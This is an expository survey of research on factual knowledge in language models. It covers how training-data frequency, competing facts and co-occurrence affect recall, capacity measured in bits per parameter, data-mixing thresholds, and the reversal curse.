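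Predicting whether a model knows a particular fact is harder than that number suggests. Liu and colleagues' best rule for English predicted that the model would recall any fact with at least 108 documents, and it was right 82 per cent of the time. But the model recalled about 80 per cent of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) also found only a small gain from using the training text. It used a simple classifier to predict which TriviaQA answers were right. With only the model's own probabilities, the classifier was 77.3 per cent accurate, and adding counts of word sequences from the training text raised this to 78.1 per cent.

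Counts are more useful for predicting accuracy at the extremes. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences from models' answers by hand. They found that 24 per cent were correct when the sentence's subject and object never appeared near each other in Wikipedia, and 81 per cent were correct when the two appeared near each other at least 20 times.

### Several mechanisms that produce the same curve

A shortage of memory would make rare facts less accurate, but so would several other things.

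Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, favour an explanation close to lossy compression. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of the results against databases. The quality of the references followed

quality = σ(α log10 P + β log10 S + γ),

where P is the number of weights, S the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For 16 models from four families, these two quantities explained 60 per cent of the variation.

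One explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has separate directions to put them in. The stored concepts overlap, so recalling one also brings up traces of the others. With N directions, a typical overlap is about 1/√N, and the model recalls a concept only if that concept's signal is stronger than this interference. If the signal grows in proportion to how often the concept appears in training text, a model with four times as many directions can recall concepts that are half as common.

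Smith and colleagues say that their results fit this account but don't prove it. Their measure of frequency is also loose. The prompt let each model pick its own ten papers, so a topic with more papers gave the model more real ones to choose from as well as more exposure in training. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) avoids this problem by asking who wrote particular papers. Models made fewer errors on papers with more citations, and this held across models and disciplines.

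Another explanation is that models get rare facts wrong because similar, more common facts compete with them. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly linked to the politician that the word "singer" has no effect. To measure this, they trained models on pairs of groups of artificial statements. The two groups in each pair shared most of their wording but had different endings, and one group had between 2 and 100 times as many statements as the other. The rate at which models gave the larger group's ending to the smaller group's prompt rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio.

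Overshadowing differs from rarity because it depends on how common a fact is compared with its rivals. A model can get a fact wrong after thousands of exposures if a similar fact appeared a hundred times as often. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models made this error more often, whereas larger models generally get more rare facts right. Both results can hold because overshadowing is one specific kind of error, and the measure divides its rate by the model's accuracy on the popular fact.

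Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to compression, in which the rare statement merges with the common one. This resembles what happened when the photocopier printed one room's area in place of another's. But a memory made of one-way links would produce the same error if most of the words in the prompt were linked to the more common ending.

A simpler possibility is that models pick whatever word often appears near the subject. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) tested this with GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Asked where Tim Mitchell was born, GPT-J answered London, which appeared with his name in 246 training documents. The right answer, Detroit, appeared with his name in 19. In 38 per cent of its errors, GPT-J gave a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. That share rose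 to 85 per cent where the right answer appeared in only about 2 per cent of the documents that mention the subject.

That rise is partly automatic, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will appear with it more often. Two other results are more convincing. Even on the rarest facts, GPT-J's answers appeared, on average, in about a quarter of the documents that mention the subject, so they weren't random. Kang and Choi also tried a method with no language model, which picked the candidate of the right type that appeared most often with the subject. It got about 60 per cent of the facts right, as many as GPT-J.

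This is a problem for the relational reading. A model that had stored which city is whose birthplace should not favour London. Zhang, Li and Wu likewise argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models learning new facts from a few texts tend to learn which words go together instead of the fact itself. GPT-J is old and small by current standards, but the problem persists. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) tested a method for catching OLMo-2-7B's false statements by flagging any statement whose two entities never appeared together in the training text. Of the errors this method missed, 59 to 68 per cent linked two entities that did appear together but in a different relation.

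Rare facts may also get too little training, since they lead to fewer weight adjustments. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that later training on common text can also overwrite those adjustments. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts during training. Each exposure slightly raised the probability the model gave the fact, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. If too little training is the cause, more passes over the same text should improve recall of rare facts, whereas they would help little if the model's memory were full.

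Counting how often a fact appears also doesn't measure how many ways the text states it. *Facts in Stats* cites work with artificial data in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns, and repeating one pattern was not enough. Common facts on the web usually appear in many wordings, so an ordinary count mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of variety.

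Kang and Choi gave models additional training on a set of facts and then tested them on those same facts. The models learned most of them, but did worse on the ones that had been rare in the original training text. Strong rival answers from the original training are a likely reason. A lack of recent exposure can't be the reason, because the models had just seen these facts.

### Missing, blurred or hard to reach

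All of these results are based on models' answers, so they don't show whether a rare fact is missing from the weights, stored too coarsely, or stored well but hard to recall.

Coverage can explain only some of the errors. Kandpal and colleagues left out questions with no relevant documents because they took a count of zero as a sign that the entity linker had failed. Even with about 10,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B got roughly two in five questions wrong. If a third of those documents contained the answer, the model was trained on it more than 3,000 times. These errors must come from failures of storage or recall, or from faults in the question or the scoring.

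In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models encode facts about entities that appeared exactly once in the training text. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored 84 per cent on these rare facts, while the models answered 54 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The gap was smaller in larger models. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode many rare facts that they fail to express. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a two-way classifier is right half the time by chance, while the chance score on a multiple-choice test depends on the number of options. A classifier can also detect signs that an answer is likely to be right without finding the answer.

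Changing only the name in a question gives clearer evidence that some facts are stored but hard to retrieve. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia's redirects to find alternative names for the same entity and tested 13 models. Pythia-12B gave the right occupation for David Guetta, a DJ, but identified him as an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also got a footballer's sport wrong under his full name, José García Castro, but right under his nickname, Pepillo II. Testing only the full name would have suggested that the model hadn't stored the fact, although a single case like this could also be a lucky guess.

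Nishida and colleagues also found that accuracy often depended on how common the entity was under all its names, not just on how common the name in the question was. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a common English version of a fact sometimes helped a model recall it in Catalan, where it was rare. Exposures under one name or in one language can therefore help with another. This is evidence against the simplest associative reading, in which links join particular strings of letters, but not against one-way links between entities.

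Frequency may also change how a model represents a relation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) looked for relations that a model represents as a single linear map, which turns the internal vector for any subject into the vector for its object. Such a map was very likely to exist once the relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough on average, even early in training. A good compressor should find rules like this, which cover many facts at once. But the map runs from subject to object, so its existence doesn't show that the model can recover the subject from the object.

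The counts cannot settle the question of direction because they ignore the order in which a document mentions the subject and object. Suppose two facts each have 100 relevant documents, but one always appears in the same order and the other appears 50 times in each. Only the associative reading predicts that the model will fail on the first fact when asked in reverse, but these studies would count the two facts the same. Most of the questions also go only from a subject, such as Dante, to an object, such as Florence, so testing this prediction would require reverse questions as well as separate counts for each order.

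## Measuring storage capacity with invented facts

Counts of how often a fact appears in web text are rough, and a model can sometimes guess a fact about an obscure subject from the subject's name. Researchers avoid both problems by inventing the facts. If a program picks each person's birth city at random from a list of 200, the name gives no hint of the city, and the answer contains exactly log2 200 bits, or about 7.64. The researchers also decide how many times each fact appears in the training data.

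Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built biographies in this way for up to 20 million invented people. Their program gives each person a name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and working city, and writes a sentence about each attribute. The employer determines the working city, so the working city adds no information. The other attributes, together with a randomly chosen pronoun, come to 47.6 bits per person. Each time a person appears in the training text, the program picks one of 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffles the order of the sentences, so a biography almost never repeats word for word.

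### From loss to stored bits

A model's loss on an answer is the answer's code length, and the weights supply the rest of the bits. If an answer is drawn evenly from D possibilities and the model gives the right one probability p, then

bits stored = log2 D − (−log2 p).

For a birth city chosen from 200, this gives:

| Probability of the right city | Bits still needed | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
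| 1 | 0 | 7.64 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 6.64 |
| 1/10 | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| 1/200 (a guess) | 7.64 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 9.97 | −2.33 |

A model that has narrowed the city down to ten equally likely candidates has stored more than half the information, but it names the right city only one time in ten. A confident wrong answer reduces the total.

Suppose a model has 20 million parameters (weights) and has trained on facts about a million people. If it still needs 7.6 of the 47.6 bits for the average person, it has stored 40 bits per person, or 40 million bits in all. Its capacity ratio is 2 bits per parameter.

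Allen-Zhu and Li also count information about which names are in use. Their program can generate 160 million different names, so encoding one takes 27.3 bits without that information. With a list of the million names in use, it still takes 19.9 bits, because any of the million could come next. They add the difference, 7.3 bits, to the count for each person. They prove that, on average over randomly generated datasets, the weights must contain at least the total number of bits computed this way, apart from some small terms. The bound holds only on average because a designer could write any single dataset into the code that runs the model and leave the weights empty.

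### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on data that covered each invented person 1,000 times. Peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter regardless of depth or width, and no model stored more than 2.3. Models stored nearly everything when the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, storing which of a million women is a person's mother takes about ten parameters.

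Extrapolating from these results, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. That would leave plenty of room for rare facts, but only if the model had seen each fact about 1,000 times and used its weights for nothing else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of capacity from Lu and colleagues (2024), who estimated that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

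The stored facts are spread widely through the model. Removing the feed-forward layers, where some researchers locate key-value pairs, did not change capacity at 1,000 exposures. The attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, can therefore store facts too. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training also had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

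This method measures encoding, because the test prompts resemble the training text. To test recall, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models produced most of the stored facts, although accuracy dropped by a factor of about 1.2 in models near their capacity limit. Recall depends on training with several wordings of each fact, but models stored only slightly fewer bits when each person had a single fixed biography.

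### Fewer exposures and junk text

With 100 exposures per person instead of 1,000, peak capacity fell from about 2 bits per parameter to about 1. The number of weights doesn't change with more exposures, so the drop is due to too little training. A fact seen 100 times can therefore be poorly stored in a model that has room for it.

Other text in the training data can greatly reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a test in which seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, describing people drawn from a separate pool of 100 million invented ones, most of whom never came up in training. With 100 exposures to each person in the useful data, capacity for useful facts was 20 times lower than without the junk. Longer training recovered most of the loss. After 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, capacity was 3, 1.5 and 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk. The model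 learned almost nothing about the junk people, so facts about them were not taking up the missing space. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning.

Two variations support that description. When the junk text covered only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm. When a special token marked the start of every useful biography, as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token didn't give the model more room, so most of the original loss can't have come from a lack of room.

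### Why random text gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with random sequences instead of facts. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits and each sequence 704, and there is no grammar or other pattern to learn. They calculated the amount memorised as the total information in the dataset minus its code length under the trained model. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

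The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers, and individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Training with 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.83. The paper summarises its results as about 3.6.

Morris and colleagues note that their figure is higher than the 2 bits found by Allen-Zhu and Li, but neither paper isolates the reason. Morris and colleagues count every token in a random sequence, while Allen-Zhu and Li don't count the sentence patterns that a model also has to learn from biographies. A model trained on biographies also has to produce the same city after many different sentences, in any order, whereas a random sequence always continues in the same way.

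The amount of training differed too. Morris and colleagues ran a million training steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so a model saw each sequence in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times. For one model that they followed closely, the total memorised was nearly the same for most dataset sizes, but it fell to about 80 per cent of that level with 4 million sequences and 55 per cent with 8 million, the two largest sets. In a million steps, the model saw each sequence in these sets about 500 and 250 times, respectively. They expect that longer training would have closed the gap.

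*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found a different constant, 0.78 bits per parameter. All three measurements support the claim that capacity grows in proportion to model size, but none gives a figure that can be applied to facts in web text.

The plateau is good evidence that a model's memory has a fixed capacity. Once the model is full, training on a larger dataset doesn't change the total number of bits it stores, so it stores fewer bits per sequence on average, as a lossy code would. We can't tell from the total whether the model stores every sequence less precisely or keeps some and drops the rest.

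Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, which contains patterns that help with prediction. As the dataset grew, the amount the models memorised about particular sequences rose to a limit and then fell, while their predictions on new text improved. The researchers suggest that a model has to share information between sequences once it can no longer store each one separately. That would give some support to the relational reading, although sharing grammar and common phrases would produce the same result.

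### A frequency below which facts are not learned

In the biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, every person in the useful data appeared equally often. Pan and colleagues used similar biographies but made some people far more common than others, following a power law. A model with 7.2 million parameters never learned facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made over the data. Larger models learned rarer facts. When all the facts were equally common, a few hundred exposures were more than enough for models to store a substantial amount, so a low count alone doesn't explain the failure.

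The thresholds match the prediction for an ideal memory-limited compressor. When Pan and colleagues made every person appear equally often in the training data, the loss instead stayed nearly flat until models reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. Models just above that size had learned some attributes of most people rather than everything about a few.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports an equally sharp threshold when biographies of 320,000 invented people were mixed into educational web text. The models had 70 million parameters and were trained on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up a quarter of the tokens or less, the models recalled under 1 per cent of the attributes, which is close to guessing. At 30 per cent biographies they recalled 7 per cent, and at 45 per cent biographies they recalled 58 per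 cent.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the models just needed more training. With biographies at 20 per cent of the tokens, they extended training to 512 billion tokens. Each biography had then appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. In further runs, they measured how long models took to reach 40 per cent accuracy. With biographies at 25 per cent of the tokens, this took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted from the trend in mixtures with a higher share of biographies.

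The biographies alone would not have filled the model. At roughly 47 bits each, they total 15 million bits, about a tenth of what 70 million parameters can hold at 2 bits each. Gu and colleagues argue that web text takes up the space instead, because it is so varied that more space always helps the model predict it. The model therefore stores a rare fact only if doing so reduces the loss more than using the same space for web text would.

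This argument implies that if loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), the threshold frequency should fall as M^(−(α+1)). Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they trained models of several sizes on a mixture containing 10,000 biographies with unequal frequencies and looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The measured exponent was 1.152, so doubling a model's size lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.2. This is fairly close agreement for a prediction based only on the loss on web text.

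The argument also implies that a model can learn more facts from a dataset with fewer people in it. Gu and colleagues trained models with 410 million parameters on mixtures in which biographies of 1.28 million people made up 20 per cent of the tokens, and accuracy was 0.4 per cent. When they kept a random half of the people and left the share of biographies at 20 per cent, each person appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37 per cent. Accuracy was 40 per cent with 720,000 people but only 1 per cent with 800,000, so the threshold is abrupt.

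Shortening the text had a similar effect. Gu and colleagues used real biographies from Wikipedia and replaced part of the text with compact entries that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. Because these entries were shorter, each fact could appear more often in the same number of tokens. When the compact entries totalled 30 per cent of the length of the original biographies, the model learned twenty times as many facts.

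### Lack of room or loss between exposures

Training longer on the same mixture is the simplest way to tell whether a model has had too few exposures to the facts or has too little capacity to store them, because more passes should fix only the first problem. By this test, the halved capacity at 100 exposures and most of the damage from junk text result from slow learning, while the thresholds found by Pan and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues are consistent with a lossy code.

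The difference between the junk text and the web text makes sense for a compressor. Storing facts about a person who never appears again has no benefit, so useful facts eventually replace the junk people in the weights. Web text contains recurring patterns, which are useful to store.

However, a fact could stay unlearned forever even in a model with room to spare, because training on other text may undo the gain from one exposure before the fact appears again. Longer training doesn't change the amount of other text between exposures. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that proposed a frequency threshold for this reason. Removing half of the people doesn't rule out this explanation either, because it also brings the exposures of each remaining person closer together.

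The link between the threshold and the loss on web text supports competition for capacity over forgetting as the explanation, since forgetting would not obviously produce that particular exponent. A more direct test would keep the spacing of a fact's exposures fixed and change only how much new information the surrounding text contains. The junk experiments come close to this, and they found that repetitive text did no harm while novel text did a lot. But a model soon learns repetitive text and stops adjusting its weights to it, so forgetting would produce the same result.

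These sharp thresholds could still produce the gradual rise in accuracy that researchers see with real training text, once accuracy is averaged over many facts. Gu and colleagues point out that real facts vary in difficulty and may each have a different threshold. They also tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models on PopQA and estimated the popularity above which each model answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. Within each family, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size. Pan and colleagues found a similar cutoff on PopQA in models that they had trained on web text. Both studies use popularity as a proxy for exposure, and neither shows whether longer training would have moved the cutoff.

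### Adding facts to a finished model

*The Cost of Compression* tests a different prediction, that errors on seen facts should rise as a memory of fixed size has to hold more facts. Wang, Xu and Guo made up random names and assigned each a digit from 0 to 9, so a random guess is wrong 90 per cent of the time. They taught these facts to already trained models by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. A setting called the rank controls the adapter's size. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had the following error rates on facts it had seen.

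| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Error rises with the number of facts, and a larger adapter delays the rise. Three other models, including a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise with rank-16 adapters. The DeepSeek model's error rate on names it had not been trained on stayed near 90 per cent, so the test separates compression error from coverage error.

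The adapters were probably not full, although the pattern is what a full memory would produce. The largest set of labels contains about 95,000 bits, while the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights. Storing which name goes with which digit takes more bits, but the gap is large. The Qwen3-8B adapter was also trained on each fact only about 20 times, and the other models 16 times, far fewer than the 100 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models were still undertrained. Training on one fact may have interfered with others, and a larger adapter may simply have learned faster. Wang, Xu and Guo treat rank only as a rough stand-in for memory and don't claim that the models follow the ideal code. Longer training at the highest load would show how much of the error comes from slow learning.

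Some of the errors were failures to recall facts that the adapter had encoded. With only 512 facts, the DeepSeek model got 4 per cent wrong when the question resembled the training text, 15 per cent when the question was a paraphrase and 19 per cent when it expressed the relation in another way.

Wang, Xu and Guo also tested whether related questions can share storage. They compared 28,672 questions with unrelated answers to the same number of questions whose answers followed from 2,868 base facts. Error was 87 per cent on the unrelated questions and 56 per cent on the related ones, so sharing helped. But error was only 8 per cent on 2,048 unrelated facts and 45 per cent on 8,192. If the model had stored each base fact once and worked out the other answers from it, its error on the related questions should have been much lower than 56 per cent.

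*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) found a similar failure to share information when the same invented facts appeared in two formats. A model with 35 million parameters was trained on 15,000 profiles, written both as biographies and as questions with answers. It answered nearly all the questions correctly but got only 18.8 per cent of the facts right when continuing a biography. The paper attributes this to the formats competing for limited capacity. But if the profiles contain about as much information as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, storing two copies of them all would take up only about 2 per cent of the model's capacity, at 2 bits per parameter. A shortage of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

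## Training experiments in which a fact is learned in one order only

To measure the effect of order, researchers have to know that a model never saw a fact stated the other way round. They can rarely check this for facts on the web, but they can guarantee it by inventing the facts themselves.

### Celebrities who do not exist

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions for imaginary celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty celebrities always appeared with the name first, and another thirty with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be written either way. Each fact had 30 wordings per order, which made 3,600 short documents. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3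 (trained the finished model further) on these documents and tested it with ten new prompts for each fact that had appeared in only one order. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had the following accuracy.

| Question | Facts trained name first | Facts trained description first |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the name, asks for the description | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Gives the description, asks for the name | 0.0% | 96.7% |

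The model can easily give a name from a description after training with the description first, but can't after training with the name first, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain this result. The 50 per cent score is lower than the 96.7 per cent score partly because the model had to reproduce the answer exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

A score of zero can miss a small gain in probability, so Berglund and colleagues checked whether training on a name-first fact made the correct name more likely after its description. They compared its log-probability with that of a random name from the training data in 12 runs across four model sizes, and found no significant difference in any run. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, or code lengths of about 15.1 and 14.8 bits,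 so learning the fact name-first saved no bits when the description came first.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The finetuned model always assigned higher probability to names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question. The GPT-3 comparison could therefore have missed a small gain for the correct names if some of the random names came from that group, because they would have raised the average for random names. In 11 of the 12 GPT-3 runs, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

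A smaller test by Berglund and colleagues avoids the problem by keeping the name the same and changing the description. They taught Llama-7b, an open model from Meta, only about Daphne Barrington. The model then assigned her name no higher probability after her own description than after someone else's. However, they used prompt tuning, which trains a prefix to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so this test is weaker evidence about what the weights store.

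### Attempts to remove the effect

Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and ran a similar search on Llama-7b, but found none that enabled the models to recall facts in reverse order. They also built a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 wordings of each fact. Trained on this dataset, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9 per cent on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0 per cent in reverse.

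In another experiment, they used instructions instead of celebrities and finetuned Llama models on 1,100 question-answer pairs. The instructions in one dataset put the question first, along the lines of "Answer this question with this answer", while those in the other put the answer first, along the lines of "Answer with this when you see this question". For 1,000 of the pairs, the data also included the question followed directly by its answer, which gave the models examples of how to carry out the instructions.

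The researchers then asked the remaining 100 questions. Models trained on question-first instructions answered more than 80 per cent correctly, while models trained on answer-first instructions scored below 7 per cent. Berglund and colleagues attribute the lower score to chance, because a model that repeats a plausible answer from training will sometimes be right. Both groups had to give the same kind of answer to the same kind of question, so only the order of the instructions can explain the gap.

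Thirty celebrities described in both orders may have been too few to teach a model that facts are reversible, especially as the other 60 were described in one order only. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a model on data in which nearly every fact appeared in both orders. Their data linked 1,000 invented entities by 20 relations, each with its own inverse, giving 20,000 facts and 40,000 statements. They left out the reverse statements of 200 facts and trained a model from scratch on the other 39,800. Its accuracy on the missing statements was still near zero.

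An ideal compressor with little memory could save space by storing each of these facts once, because the text requires predictions in both directions for 99 per cent of them. But the model probably had room for two copies. Storing every fact twice would take about 400,000 bits, which a model with only 200,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. The result shows that a model trained on next-token prediction doesn't learn to reverse a new fact from thousands of two-way examples, but it doesn't show what a model would do without room for two copies.

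Newer models fail in the same way. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, finetuned three standard left-to-right models on facts stated in one order. After training on statements that went from parent to child, one of them, the reasoning model Qwen-3.5-4B, named the child correctly 99 per cent of the time and the parent 3 per cent. The highest reverse score for any of the three models on any dataset was 15.9 per cent. The test limited answers to 32 tokens, too few for lengthy reasoning.

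Some training recipes reduce the failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that a model with a billion parameters reached 50 per cent accuracy in reverse with their recipe, compared with almost zero after training on forward facts alone.

### Models trained from scratch

GPT-3 and Llama had already learned from a large part of the web before finetuning, and a model might store a few thousand short documents added at the end differently from text it sees throughout training. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch, in work published within days of Berglund and colleagues' paper. They trained the models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, similar to the ones they later used to measure capacity. Every biography began with the person's name.

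The reverse task, called "inverse search," had ten versions. The hardest asked for a person's full name given only a birth date, and the easiest asked for just the first name given all six attributes. The attributes contain nearly 47 bits of information, and picking one person out of 100,000 takes about 17, so the easiest question almost always had only one right answer. The models also trained on inverse questions for half of the people, so they had seen what kind of answer to give. On the other half, their accuracy was near zero in every version.

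The models had stored the facts, since they answered more than 96 per cent of forward questions about people in the test half when the training data contained five differently worded and shuffled versions of each biography. Inverse search still failed when Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, trained larger models on millions of people, or used the Llama and Mistral designs. It improved only when they moved the name later in the biography, so that some attributes came before it.

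Order also affected which parts of an answer a model could give. Some models could give a full birth date but not the year alone, although the name always came before the year in the text. The month and day came between them, and the models apparently had to write those out first. When the biographies always gave an employer before the employer's city, models that had to supply both did well if they gave the employer first and badly if they gave the city first. These failures fit the associative reading well, since they suggest that a model can recall some facts only after writing out the text that preceded them in training.

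Novels allow a similar test on real text, because their sentences nearly always appear in the same order. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li present this only as an illustration, since they couldn't examine GPT-4's training text.

### Word order and the meaning of relations

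Reversing a question often changes the relation as well as the order of the names. For example, "Tom Cruise's mother" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son". A model might therefore fail the reversed question because it hasn't learned how "mother" and "son" are connected.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about the families, friends and jobs of invented people. For one set of people, the text included both a relation and its inverse. For the people in the test, it left out the inverse. For example, it might include "A is the father of B" but not "B is the son of A". The question "Who is the son of A?" then requires the inverse relation in the original order, because it gives A and asks for B. "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation but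 reverses the order.

With suitable training, the models answered more than 95 per cent of the questions that required an inverse relation but kept A before B. They did far worse on questions that gave B and asked for A. The gap was about the same for relations that are their own inverse, such as "friend". A model doesn't have to learn a second relation to reverse a friendship, so the order of the names must cause most of the failure. For people's jobs, which the text stated in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

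The result is based on a narrow range of sentences and relations, and most of the figures come from single training runs. Still, it counts against one defence of the relational reading. These models had learned what the relations mean and could apply that knowledge to a stored fact, but they could not produce the first name when given the second.

### Evidence from pretraining

Training a large model from scratch for each experiment would be very expensive, so researchers can use influence functions to study pretraining instead. These estimate how much adding a particular training sequence would change the log-probability of a given completion to a prompt. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was"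 and the completion "George Washington", the most influential training sequences they found consistently mentioned the office before the name.

Grosse and colleagues then wrote sentences about an invented person, Zorald Pfaff, the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and estimated the influence each sentence would have. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as its meaning stayed the same and the name came after the other information. Putting the name first greatly reduced the sentence's influence. Deleting the part about the presidency did not change the remaining influence, so it came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the fact.

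The same pattern appeared in translation. For a prompt that asked for a Mandarin version of an English passage, most of the 100 most influential sequences had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin first in those sequences generally cut their influence by a factor of at least ten. In an example the paper prints in full, the influence score fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030. A version with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020, so the English text added little when it came second.

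This evidence connects the finetuning experiments to ordinary pretraining and shows that the effect isn't limited to names and biographies. It is less direct, however, because no one trained a model on the test sentences. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change near the model's final weights, so, as Grosse and colleagues point out, a model could still learn to generalise across word orders in a way that this approximation doesn't capture.

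### Statements that should not be reversed

Sometimes a model is right not to reverse a statement. "Paris is a city" doesn't make Paris the answer to "Which place is a city?", because thousands of other places are cities too. Jeon and colleagues warn that swapping A and B in "A is B" can end up testing "over-reversal" instead of reversal. A fair test needs a reverse question whose answer follows from the original fact.

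Berglund and colleagues intended each description to fit only one person. Their data contains only one director of "A Journey Through Time", for example, so the reverse question has a definite answer. The comparison with random names is informative even if some descriptions fit several people. If a description fitted ten of the 30 celebrities equally well, a model that could use the relation in both directions would lower its loss on the correct name by about 1.6 bits. GPT-3 showed no such reduction.

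Another objection is that language models learn to predict what people write, so a model might store "B is A" but still give it a low probability because it predicts that the sentence is unlikely to appear. Berglund and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but reply that people often state the same fact in both orders, so a model that had learned how people write should give "B is A" a higher probability after seeing "A is B". The objection is harder to apply to Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment, in which 99 per cent of the facts appeared in both orders, so a good predictor should have predicted that the rest would too.

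### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

If the original statement is in the prompt, even small models can reverse it. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models the statement and three worked examples, every model size scored 100 per cent in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.7 per cent in one direction. The task is easy because the prompt contains only a few names and the model can copy the right one.

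Lampinen and colleagues put the entire set of celebrity documents in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt and checked whether the model gave the correct name a higher probability than three others. It was right almost every time. A model finetuned on the same documents scored near zero, while a model that had never seen them scored near chance. The information and the questions were the same, so the finetuned model's failure must come from how training puts facts into the weights or how the model retrieves them. The prompt's advantage over finetuning was smaller for comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

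After finetuning on the articles in one of Lampinen and colleagues' datasets, Gemini reversed statements more often than chance, though much less often than with the articles in its prompt. The 2,200 short articles described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The categories formed a hierarchy, and different articles often repeated or supported the same facts.

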